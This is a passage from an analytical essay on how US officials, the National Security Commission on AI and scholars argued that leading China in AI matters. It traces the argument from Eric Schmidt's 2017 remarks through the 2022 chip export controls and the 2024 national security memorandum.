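The comparison concerns the size of AI's effects. The four technologies differ in how long a lead lasted. America's nuclear monopoly ended after four years. Americans flew the first aeroplane in 1903, but by 1914 the European powers had far stronger air forces. In computing, the United States stayed ahead for decades. Allen and Chan used these histories mainly to ask how governments had managed each technology, and they wanted Washington to reduce the risk of catastrophe as well as preserve its lead. They made a good case that AI could have large effects, but they also expected much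 of it to be cheap and commercial, which is a reason to doubt that a lead would last.

### What Eric Schmidt predicted

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt spoke at a meeting of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. He had read China's plan and summed it up in three dates, according to the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017).

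| | Goal in China's plan | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | World-leading in some areas | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the primary centre of AI innovation | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

Schmidt's wording is harsher than the plan's, and "dominate" is his own word, but he presented the dates as Beijing's goals. When an audience member asked for his own forecast, he said he assumed the American lead would continue for five years and the two countries would then "possibly" be level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

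Journalists confused the goals in China's plan with Schmidt's forecast. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presents the plan's goal for 2025 as his prediction, though the article quotes his actual forecast. Despite its headline, World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) also reports that he expected America to stay ahead for five years. Washington Examiner's *Google* turned a remark about industries into a plan by China's military to "dominate". A State Department official who was in the room told Schmidt that Schmidt had said China would be ahead by 2020. Schmidt did not correct him, though he resisted the official's phrase "arms race".

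He had evidence that AI was useful. In two weeks, DeepMind's software had made Google's data centres 15 per cent more energy-efficient than the company's engineers had managed. But he did not explain how a leading country would stay ahead. When asked about export limits, he doubted they would work well, because so many people understood the mathematics and AI has no equivalent of the fissile material in a bomb. If he was right, rivals could catch up fairly easily.

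Schmidt wanted more money for research and easier immigration, including for Iranian computer scientists, whom he said he wanted "working for Alphabet and Google". He recalled that Washington had founded NASA in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and that the country had gained from its motorways whether or not it needed them to move missiles. He said the country could act on AI from fear or from a wish to lead, and "I don't care how we get there". DARPA's managers had taken a similar view of the Japanese threat in 1983.

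### The National Defense Strategy

The *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy*, which defence secretary James Mattis released on 19 January 2018, made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main concern, instead of terrorism. It listed AI with seven other technologies, including hypersonic weapons and biotechnology, that would ensure the United States could "fight and win the wars of the future". Mattis and his staff did not explain how any of the eight would do this.

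Elsewhere in the same document, however, they wrote that success now went to the country that better integrates a new technology and adapts its way of fighting, rather than to the one that develops it first. They also warned that rivals would have access to commercial technology. They offered no evidence for the point about integration either, but historians of military revolutions, such as Krepinevich, had long defended it.

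The Congressional Research Service (2018), which briefs members of Congress, introduced its report on AI with Putin's remark about ruling the world, followed by Elon Musk's letter asking the United Nations to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. The January 2019 edition, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2019), replaced the letter with the Pentagon's line about winning future wars and linked it to Putin's remark with the word "Similarly". This change made the two governments appear to agree and removed the warning that had followed Putin's boast.

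### Horowitz's engine

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, examined the claim more carefully than most people who repeated it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (May 2018), he asked what would have to be true for Putin and Schmidt to be right.

Horowitz described AI as an "enabling" technology, closer to the internal combustion engine or electricity than to a missile, which has one purpose. AI can go into a tank, a supply office or a factory. The image-recognition method that sorts holiday photographs can also sort drone video, as in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme of the time. So a country can't possess AI in the way it possesses a bomb, and being ahead in one use may mean little in another. Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, systems built for one task, because he expected it to matter most over the next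 two decades. Today's language models handle many tasks, so they fit his framework less neatly.

Horowitz argued that how long a lead lasts depends on where the technology comes from. Commercial technology spreads fast. In the nineteenth century, companies built railways in many countries because merchants wanted quick freight, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, firms in Germany, Japan or Singapore could follow the leaders closely. Armed forces would then have systems of similar quality and might compete by building more of them. He thought this contest would resemble the rivalry over steel and chemicals around 1900, which involved many countries and companies, more than the two-sided race to the moon.

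Technology with only military uses spreads slowly because rivals have to steal it or work it out for themselves, as with stealth aircraft. Software that manages a battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian equivalent, and any system used in the field must withstand hacking and jamming. If the important uses of AI are like this, the first country to develop them could keep a substantial advantage, and competition would stay among a few great powers. Expensive computing would have a similar effect, though a trained algorithm needs much less computing power to run. Horowitz did not say which case was more likely. Since 2018 private firms have built the leading models, as in his first case, but the cost of training them has risen so far that few firms can afford it.

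Horowitz also argues that armed forces gain power from a technology only when they reorganise to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals favoured battleships and used carrier planes mainly to spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies changed naval war by using carriers as floating airfields. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany won in France because it combined them better. Under Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, the money and organisational change an innovation requires determine how quickly it spreads and who gains from it.

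Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country devises a way to control swarms of drones but needs six years to retrain its forces, because its senior officers made their careers in large ships and crewed aircraft. A rival copies the software after two years and retrains in three, so it has working swarms a year before the inventor. Horowitz thought the strongest military power was most at risk of being overtaken in this way. He saw a warning in the US Navy's choice of a drone that refuels crewed aircraft over a stealthy armed one, and thought the United States was spending less than its rhetoric implied.

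He wrote only one paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said that being first to AGI might lock in economic or military leadership, which would be a real end point to the competition. He thought it unlikely that any country would get that far ahead before others caught up, but he gave no argument for this. The question is part of the debate over how fast an intelligence explosion would be.

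Horowitz's article is the best-supported text from these years on the military form of the claim. He argues that a lead in AI could shift the balance of power, but only if the technology is hard to copy and the leader's armed forces change to suit it. He expected a security dilemma either way, because countries would hurry to get ahead if AI spread slowly and to keep up if it spread fast. He also accepted that the space-race comparison, though imprecise, might be useful if it made officials act.

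### Objections to the phrase "arms race"

Other scholars thought such comparisons did harm. In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can make governments feel insecure and less willing to negotiate, even if nobody is racing. If a race does start, developers have reason to cut corners on safety. If someone wins, power may end up in very few hands. The first danger is the hardest to demonstrate, because doing so requires showing that words changed a government's behaviour. They argued for it by reasoning and did not measure it. They proposed talking about AI as a shared project for the common good.

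Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding objected in *Foreign Affairs* that November to zero-sum thinking, in which every Chinese gain counts as an American loss. People, money and published research move between the two countries, and both can benefit from a discovery made in either. A government that overlooked this might cut off exchanges that benefit it. Someone concerned with relative gains could accept all this and still worry that China gains more.

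Heather Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that "arms race" was the wrong frame, because AI is a family of techniques with mostly civilian uses, not a weapon that states stockpile. In 2021 Paul Scharre of CNAS added that AI spending did not fit the term either. Scholars usually reserve it for rivals whose military budgets climb unusually fast in response to each other, and estimates put AI at less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre still worried that rivals would rush unsafe systems into service, which can happen without a rise in spending.

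These are good reasons to drop the phrase, but they do less to weaken the claim that a lead matters, because an engine can change the distribution of power more than any weapon. In 1790 Europe and India each made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and China about a third. By 1900, after the industrial revolution, Europe made 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Europe's example supports the economic form of the claim over about a century. However, several countries shared the lead, and in 1914 they went to war with one another.

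### February 2019

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. He called that leadership "of paramount importance" to the country's economic and national security and to keeping the development of AI in line with American values. He told agencies to give AI research priority, share data and computing power, train workers and protect critical technology from "strategic competitors". The order provided no new money and gave no evidence that a lead brings security, though the remark about values suggests a mechanism, which is that whoever leads can influence how others use the technology. Trump made the claim mainly in its economic form and did not say that leading in AI would bring world rule.

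The next day the Department of Defense published a summary of its AI strategy. Officials promised to speed up the adoption of AI, create "a force fit for our time" and preserve access to markets that would improve Americans' standard of living. Much of this came from the previous year's defence strategy. In it, the department had warned that the country would lose influence, allies and access to markets if it failed to meet its defence objectives, and that without steady investment its forces would have "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". In the AI strategy, officials listed nearly the same consequences for failing to adopt AI. The earlier warning was about military funding in general, and they added no evidence that it applied to AI in particular.

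The Pentagon emphasised adoption, as Horowitz did, but it had made that point four months before his article appeared, so the article can't have been its source. The officials also included a chapter on leading in military ethics and AI safety, which partly addresses the fear that rivals will cut corners. Google employees had protested against Project Maven in 2018, and the Pentagon's need to win back engineers may explain the chapter better than any academic paper. The officials did not take up the scholars' doubt about whether a lead would last. Allen later joined the Pentagon's new AI centre, and Horowitz worked for the department from 2022 to 2024.

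By the end of 2019, analysts agreed much more about AI's importance than about what it would do. The Congressional Research Service reported in November that most analysts expected AI to have at least an evolutionary effect on war, while a few expected hardly any. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) noted "little clarity" about how AI would change security, even as senior officials suggested that it might alter the nature of war. In the foreword to the Atlantic Council's *A Candle in the Dark* (2019), a former defence secretary complained that the United States still lacked a coherent strategy and warned, without explaining how, that ceding leadership would endanger the international order that America upholds.

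The Intercept (July 2019) attacked the discussion of beating China at AI because nobody said what that meant. It pointed out that Facebook and Google were using the Chinese threat to argue against regulation, and that some of the uses of AI in which China led involved watching its own citizens, a contest in which "second place sounds more than fine". The article is a polemic, and it exaggerates how little people explained. It quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who argued that the leader sets the rules. He said of the nuclear arms race, "If we had not been the leader, we would not have ..." However, the United States had to negotiate its main nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union, its closest rival.

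Fortune (2020) wrote that advocates of AI appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance to create urgency about federal funding. At the event it covered, Will Hurd, a Republican congressman preparing a national AI strategy with a Democratic colleague, named China several times as the biggest threat, while speakers barely mentioned the American technology giants. An interest in funding is a reason to ask the people making a claim for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. Schmidt, who still owned a large stake in Alphabet, was by then chairing the commission that Congress had set up in 2018 to advise it on AI and national security.

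## What did the National Security Commission on AI argue, and on what evidence?

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) told Congress and the president that the United States must win a competition with China over AI. Its members gave good reasons to think that AI will matter to economies and armies. They gave much less support for the idea that a lead in AI lasts, although their argument for winning depends on it.

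### The commission

Congress created the NSCAI in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which Trump signed in August 2018. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, who had put AI at the centre of the Third Offset Strategy, was vice-chair. The commissioners included Safra Catz, who ran the software company Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud-computing business; Andrew Moore, who led Google's cloud AI work; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Jason Matheny, who had directed IARPA when it commissioned Allen and Chan's 2017 report. The others included a NASA scientist, a university president and former officials.

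The commission began work in spring 2019. Its members explain in the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* that AI was changing too fast for them to save their advice for the end, so they sent the government recommendations as they went along. Their interim report of November 2019 set out seven principles but made no final recommendations (Breaking Defense, 2019). According to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, departments lent the commission civilian and military staff, and the commissioners supplied draft laws and executive orders with their advice. That made the advice easy to adopt. By the time the commissioners voted unanimously for the final report on 1 March 2021, Congress had already put some of their advice into the defence act for 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

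The commissioners' language about China hardened between 2019 and 2021. Lavoix (2019), in *U.S. National Security Commission for Artificial Intelligence Interim report*, noted that they had called China a challenge and not a threat. By 2021 they described it as "a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests".

### The argument in six steps

The commissioners did not number their argument, but it has six steps, spread over the executive summary, the chairs' letter and several chapters.

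1. AI gives an advantage in every field, civilian or military. NSCAI reasoned that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person helps whoever has it. This is an argument. The commissioners thought AI's effects would be so broad that even a general-purpose technology like electricity was no comparison, though they then borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields".

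2. Economic strength brings world leadership. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the report's ninth chapter, the commissioners wrote that the nation with the "most resilient and productive economic base" would be best placed to lead the world. This is the economic form of the claim, and here it is an assertion, though Europe's rise in the nineteenth century lends it some support. It also concerns the strength of a whole economy rather than a lead in AI.

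3. China could overtake the United States within ten years. The commissioners had evidence for this. They cited Chinese advances in language processing and face recognition, a large output of respected research papers, and heavy investment in start-ups. They also noted that American federal spending on research had fallen to 0.7 per cent of national output in 2018, from a peak above 2 per cent. They acknowledged that the leading indexes still put the United States ahead, and predicted only that China stood "a reasonable chance". The ten years run until 2031.

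4. China intends to overtake. The evidence is China's own plans, which the commissioners read as showing that Beijing expects AI to reshape military and economic competition. The plans are good evidence of ambition, since the State Council did aim for a world-leading position by 2030. As evidence of what AI will do, they make this step a repetition. The State Council had itself pointed to foreign governments' AI strategies to show that AI mattered, so each side was relying partly on the other's opinion.

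5. American forces will lose their superiority unless they adopt AI faster. In NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* the commissioners wrote that China and Russia both "believe" AI will let them offset American strength, which is again a repetition. Their expert witness was General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking American officer, who had told senators in June 2017 that "within five years we will lose our ability to project power". But Dunford was warning a budget hearing about the effects of unsteady funding, and the words they quoted do not mention AI. Five years later the United States could still send forces around the world. The commissioners had a better case in their own reasoning about speed. People cannot react quickly enough to swarms of drones or automated cyber attacks, they argued, so an army without AI would be helpless against one that has it. This shows that an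 army needs AI, which falls short of showing that it needs the best AI.

6. An early lead grows. The commissioners wrote, "We know advances in AI build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages." They attached no source, example or explanation to this sentence, so it is an assertion.

The argument depends most on the sixth step. Without it, China might overtake the United States for a few years and then fall behind again, and neither country would have won anything permanent. The commissioners came closest to defending this step in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where Schmidt and Work observed that the most advanced AI needed ever more computing power and data, and worried that only a few large companies and powerful states could afford them. High costs do keep out small countries, but China is one of the powerful states. Schmidt and Work also described AI as "often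 open-source, and diffusing rapidly", which suggests that followers can catch up.

The commission's account of the chip industry is also evidence against the idea that first-mover advantages last. The commission wrote that the United States had led in microelectronics for decades, yet by 2021 depended almost entirely on foreign factories for the most advanced chips.

From these steps the commissioners concluded that the country "must win", but they did not define winning. The closest they came was the aim that the United States should keep its leadership in innovation and its position in the world, with no indication of how long. The Chinese government was also using AI to watch and repress its citizens and was exporting the methods, and the commissioners wanted democracies to shape how other countries used the technology. This is an argument for influence over standards and exports, and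 it would hold even if neither country had a lead.

None of the six steps requires AGI. The commissioners wrote mostly about the military and economic forms of the claim, and treated AI as many technologies whose value depends on organisation. In NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* they wrote that AI-enabled war "will not hinge on a single new weapon", and that advantage would come from combining data, algorithms, networks, weapons and new ways of operating. They called leadership in AI necessary but not sufficient for leadership in technology overall. Like Horowitz, they thought armed forces that were slow to reorganise could lose their advantage, and warned that the Pentagon still had an "Industrial Age mentality".

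### Cooperation and arms control

The commissioners proposed "targeted disentanglement" from China in sensitive sectors rather than a complete break. They warned that severing ties between American and Chinese researchers and companies could harm Americans, and described many of those ties as good for both sides. They also proposed regular high-level talks about technology, including joint work on climate change and disaster relief. In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) they advised keeping talks on military crises separate, so that quarrels about other matters would not interrupt them.

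The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* presented the report as a call for an all-out drive to "overtake" China. The commissioners thought the United States was ahead and wanted it to stay there, but the magazine was right that the report mainly emphasizes competition. Cooperation takes up a small part of the report, and the commissioners did not estimate the downsides of a faster technology race.

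The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human instruction. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it objected that states had not agreed on how to define such weapons after years of talks at the United Nations. It argued that nobody could verify compliance, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors read their weapons' software, and none would. It predicted that Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would restrain only the countries that kept it.

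The point about verification is the strongest, because a drone that needs permission to fire can look identical to one that does not. The prediction about broken promises has weaker evidence. The commissioners cited Russia's use of poorly performing ground robots in Syria and a Chinese armed drone, the Blowfish A3. Their evidence that the drone can attack autonomously was the manufacturer's advertising.

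Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also objected, saying the commission's approach would lead to "grave violations of international law" (The Next Web, 2021). Just Security argued that the commissioners should have examined more closely what unpredictable weapons might do to civilians. The commissioners argued that better target recognition could save lives, citing a study which found that American forces in Afghanistan caused about half of their civilian casualty incidents by misidentifying the target. That finding supports using AI to identify targets more than it supports letting a weapon choose when to fire.

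The commissioners took a different view of nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorise a nuclear launch, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They thought these pledges would help even though nobody could verify them either. They compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. But they also wrote that a country confident of its rivals' restraint would have less reason to automate its own launches. That situation is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, where such confidence would make no difference.

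Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each score 4 if neither automates its launches and 1 if both do. If only one automates, it scores 3, because it gains some speed but risks an accident, and the other scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* and automating is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. A pledge that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore change a government's choice, even though nobody can check it. If automating alone were worth 5, as in a prisoner's dilemma, automating would always be the better choice and the pledge would be useless.

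An unverifiable agreement can work where neither side much wants the dangerous system. The commissioners treated nuclear launches as such a case and autonomous weapons as the opposite, which is consistent with their belief that AI brings a large advantage on the battlefield. A reader who doubts that advantage has less reason to reject limits on the weapons.

They also suggested milder measures. One was an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet, like the 1972 agreement that American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions at sea. Another was "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop machines from widening a conflict without a human decision. They considered sharing safeguards with Russia and China, as the United States had shared locks that prevent the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. They rejected a ban for now but left open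 limits on particular types of weapon once these could be verified. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* noted that the commissioners rejected a binding ban and worried about AI in battlefield decisions.

### What they wanted the government to do

| Aim | Figure or target | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | Double federal funding every year, to $32 billion in 2026 | Research makes the country richer |
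| Pentagon AI research | At least $8 billion a year, against about $1.5 billion for core AI | AI changes who wins battles |
| Chips | Stay at least two generations ahead of China; perhaps $35 billion for factories at home | The gap with China matters in itself |
| Talent | Thousands of fellowships, a digital service academy, easier visas for skilled immigrants | Experts are scarce, and countries compete for them |
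| Military adoption | Armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 | Slow use wastes good technology |

To reach $32 billion in 2026, the government would have needed to start from $1 billion in 2021 and double it five times. Adding the Pentagon's $8 billion gives the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". They expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions in the following years. For comparison, they cited the $10 billion that President Eisenhower and Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, about $96 billion in 2021 money.

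The commissioners supported the figure for the Pentagon with a chart projecting military AI spending and adoption to 2030. It showed adoption rising faster if annual spending rose from $1.5 billion to $8 billion. The projection was based on a correlation, and adoption may lead to spending as well as result from it. The commissioners warned that faults in the budget data gave their spending estimates "significant, difficult to estimate margins of error". They also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least 3.4 per cent of its budget on science and technology generally.

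Most of these proposals would be worth considering even if a lead in AI were not decisive. Research benefits a country whether or not China does more of it, and so does training officers better. The chip target is the exception, because it is measured against a rival. Each new generation of chips does the same calculations with less energy, and one has usually arrived every two or three years, so a two-generation gap is roughly four to six years.

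Keeping a lead in advanced chips was an odd target for a country that no longer made the most advanced ones. Schmidt and Work pointed out that most of them came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China. Taiwan held the lead, and the United States shared in it as a customer and as a supplier of tools and designs. The commissioners also recommended slowing China by working with allies to control exports of the machines that make advanced chips, an idea that Washington took much further in October 2022.

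### Complaints about the commission itself

The most damaging complaint was about financial conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sold cloud computing to the government or wanted to, and each had an executive on the commission. The commissioners then recommended that the Pentagon use a "pool of vetted cloud providers" and that the government build a national research infrastructure partly out of cloud services. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and firms connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. His spokesperson said he had followed all the rules.

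That may well be true, but the commissioners still had an interest. A better defence is that the commission needed people who knew how large organisations adopt AI. Schmidt and Work wrote that the business leaders were the members most frustrated by the government's slowness, because they had seen other organisations adopt it. They also argued that the research infrastructure would reduce concentration by giving universities computing power that only large companies could afford. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and by then one of the industry's best-known critics, replied in 2021 that academics would be renting it from the same companies. The commissioners' interests are a reason to check the cloud recommendations closely, but they have little bearing on whether China was catching up.

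The commission was also accused of secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it in 2019 for its records and for access to its meetings. A federal judge ruled that December that the freedom of information law applied to the commission, and in June 2020 that the law on open meetings did too. The commissioners did not mention the lawsuit in their final report. They described themselves as committed to transparency, citing five public sessions lasting about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages released and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment.

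The commission also heard from outside groups. In a comment to the commission, the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other research groups asked the commissioners to treat pandemics as part of their main subject. In their final report, the commissioners called for biosecurity to become a top priority, though the pandemic itself may have persuaded them.

Critics also said that American officials mistook Chinese plans for Chinese achievements. Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford, had told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019 that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI technology, because American research was better and American firms led in the chips and software that AI depends on. The NSCAI could reply that it looked at results as well. Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications",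 and face recognition was a fair example. But China could be level in applications and still be behind in research, chips and software, and the State Council had admitted in 2017 that it was behind in these.

Others were enthusiastic. Two analysts at CNAS, which Work had once run, called the report "one of the most comprehensive documents on AI competitiveness ever written" in a post reproduced in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. The trade press shortened the commission's argument, as it had shortened Putin's. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* opened with a choice between fielding AI quickly and risking defeat in "the next big war". The commissioners had written that the armed forces *could* lose their technical advantage within a decade, which would not necessarily mean losing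 a war.

### What became of the proposals

In August 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in the United States, slightly more than the commission had suggested. The commission was only one influence on the law. Senators had introduced an early version in 2020, and a chip shortage during the pandemic had stopped car factories.

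The larger sums for AI research never came. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer was still asking for $32 billion a year, a figure it credited to the commission. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget, far below the commission's $8 billion, though the two figures may not count the same things. Congress did not set up the digital service academy. No president has created the Technology Competitiveness Council, a White House body under the vice-president that the commissioners had made central to their strategy.

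The proposal to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, one of those that had least to do with winning, did better. The Biden administration said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that a human would remain involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. The commissioners had reported that Chinese experts were reluctant to promise this in unofficial talks, so the agreement is some evidence that a government can change its position on AI and weapons even during a technology race.

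The commission closed in October 2021. Matheny went to the White House and then became president of RAND. Schmidt set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation, to continue the commission's work, and Ylli Bajraktari, its executive director, became SCSP's president. SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* has a chapter titled "The Six Challenges the United States Must Win", which repeats the NSCAI's use of "win". SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023) proposed "an organizational home" for technology strategy, which resembles the council that no president had created.

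Schmidt and Bajraktari modeled SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (April 2023) on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that urged President Truman to build up American forces against the Soviet Union. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South that June. The model fits a contest between two powers, but the Soviet Union had few commercial and scientific ties with America. The NSCAI had described many such ties between America and China, and advised against cutting them.

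SCSP argued differently in a later paper on industrial strategy, where it called technology diffusion "the key driver of long-term productivity growth" and wanted the government to promote it. This argument is easier to defend than the NSCAI's sentence about first-mover advantages, because it does not require the United States to stay ahead in invention. The Chinese government was also preparing to compete on diffusion, with targets for spreading AI through the economy.

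## Why did US policy move from staying ahead to holding China back?

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain foundational technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Officials justified the restrictions mainly by citing how China's armed forces used computers. It is harder to establish whether they also believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, and the evidence is thinnest for 2022, when the policy changed.

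### Sullivan's speech

Sullivan was speaking at a summit of SCSP, the organisation Eric Schmidt had set up to continue the NSCAI's work. In the prepared text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), he described the old approach to export controls as a "sliding scale", under which America only had to stay a couple of generations ahead. The NSCAI had recommended a lead of at least two generations in chips eighteen months earlier.

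The gap between American chips and those China can buy depends on whether the export limit moves with American technology or stays fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American firms bring out a new generation of chips every two years and Washington lets China buy anything at least two generations old. The limit rises with each new generation, so the gap stays at two. If Washington instead fixes the limit where it is today, the gap reaches five generations after six years, unless Chinese firms learn to make better chips themselves. A government that wants the widest possible gap therefore has a reason to restrict factory equipment as well as chips. It also has a reason to slow its rival's progress, since delaying the rival by one generation widens the gap as much as advancing by one.

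The only reason Sullivan gave for the new aim was the "foundational nature" of technologies such as advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and memory chips, which store the data. Earlier in the speech he had roughly explained what he meant by saying that 80 per cent of American success would depend on 20 per cent of technologies. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers" for the rest. He said computing, in which he included AI, was producing discoveries in almost every science, new sources of growth and more modern armed forces. Xi Jinping had made much the same point in 2018 with his image of the lead goose. This is a decent argument that these technologies have large effects, and it supports the economic and military forms of the claim equally well.

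He added that America faced a competitor determined to overtake it and willing to spend "nearly limitless resources". He also pointed to Russia, which was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment after the United States and its allies restricted technology exports in response to the invasion of Ukraine. Sullivan concluded that controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and in time weaken them on the battlefield. In this passage he came closest to saying that the United States should hold a rival back. But Russia's use of dishwasher chips also suggests that an army can do a good deal of fighting without advanced ones.

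Sullivan did not explain why a two-generation lead was no longer enough. Chips were already foundational under the sliding scale, and a country two generations ahead has the better ones. He needed a reason why a wide lead brings more security than a narrow one. Perhaps a close follower can catch up suddenly, or the best AI needs so much computing that small differences in chips become large differences in cost. He also did not say how large a lead would be enough, and he did not mention AGI.

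He had been more explicit about the dangers a year earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he spoke of competitors who dominate critical supply chains and use them to coerce others, and of surveillance systems that punish and condition people on a large scale. SCSP, his host in 2022, was blunter. It warned that losing to China would transform Americans' daily lives, and cited China's use of its technology platforms to extract data and punish critics. These are serious reasons not to depend on Chinese suppliers, but a country can avoid that dependence with a modest lead, or with none if it has friendly suppliers.

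### The reasons for the October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful computing chips to China. The bureau would refuse most applications. The rule also covered equipment for factories making advanced chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists thresholds that include logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and memory chips with 128 or more layers. These limits are fixed, so they work like the second policy in the example above unless the bureau changes them.

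The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming. China was also using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI to watch its citizens. As evidence, the bureau cited its 2015 restrictions on sales to four Chinese organisations over supercomputers believed to be used for nuclear weapons work, and an April 2021 report by American intelligence agencies that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

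The rule also covered ordinary Chinese companies, though those reasons would seem to call for controls only on weapons laboratories and the army. The bureau explained this by pointing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the arms industry. An American exporter who sells to a civilian buyer in China often cannot tell where the chips will end up, so the bureau controlled the chips themselves instead of relying on what buyers said they would do with them.

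The bureau argued that AI and supercomputers make an army more effective, but it did not go as far as the military form of the claim, that the side with better AI wins. It cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 as a sign of what Beijing intended.

Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology with military applications from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". This is the officials' best answer to the suspicion that a theory of dominance lay behind the controls, because a government can want to stop a rival from simulating nuclear explosions on American chips without having a view on who would win a war or on AGI. When the bureau revised the rules a year later, it repeated in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the aim had been to restrict China's military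 modernisation.

The military explanation fits the rule better than it fits Sullivan's speech. Preventing particular military uses means restricting only the chips those uses require, while seeking the largest possible lead sets no limit on what to restrict. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) described the rule as part of a new approach of "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed. The timing supports this reading, though the bureau did not refer to the speech when it gave its reasons. Probably both aims shaped the rule, with the military one easier to defend in a regulation.

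### The 2024 memorandum

Two years later the administration explained why the lead itself mattered. On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). He warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not adopt AI quickly and responsibly. He wrote that ceding the country's technological edge would greatly harm its security and weaken human rights and democratic norms worldwide.

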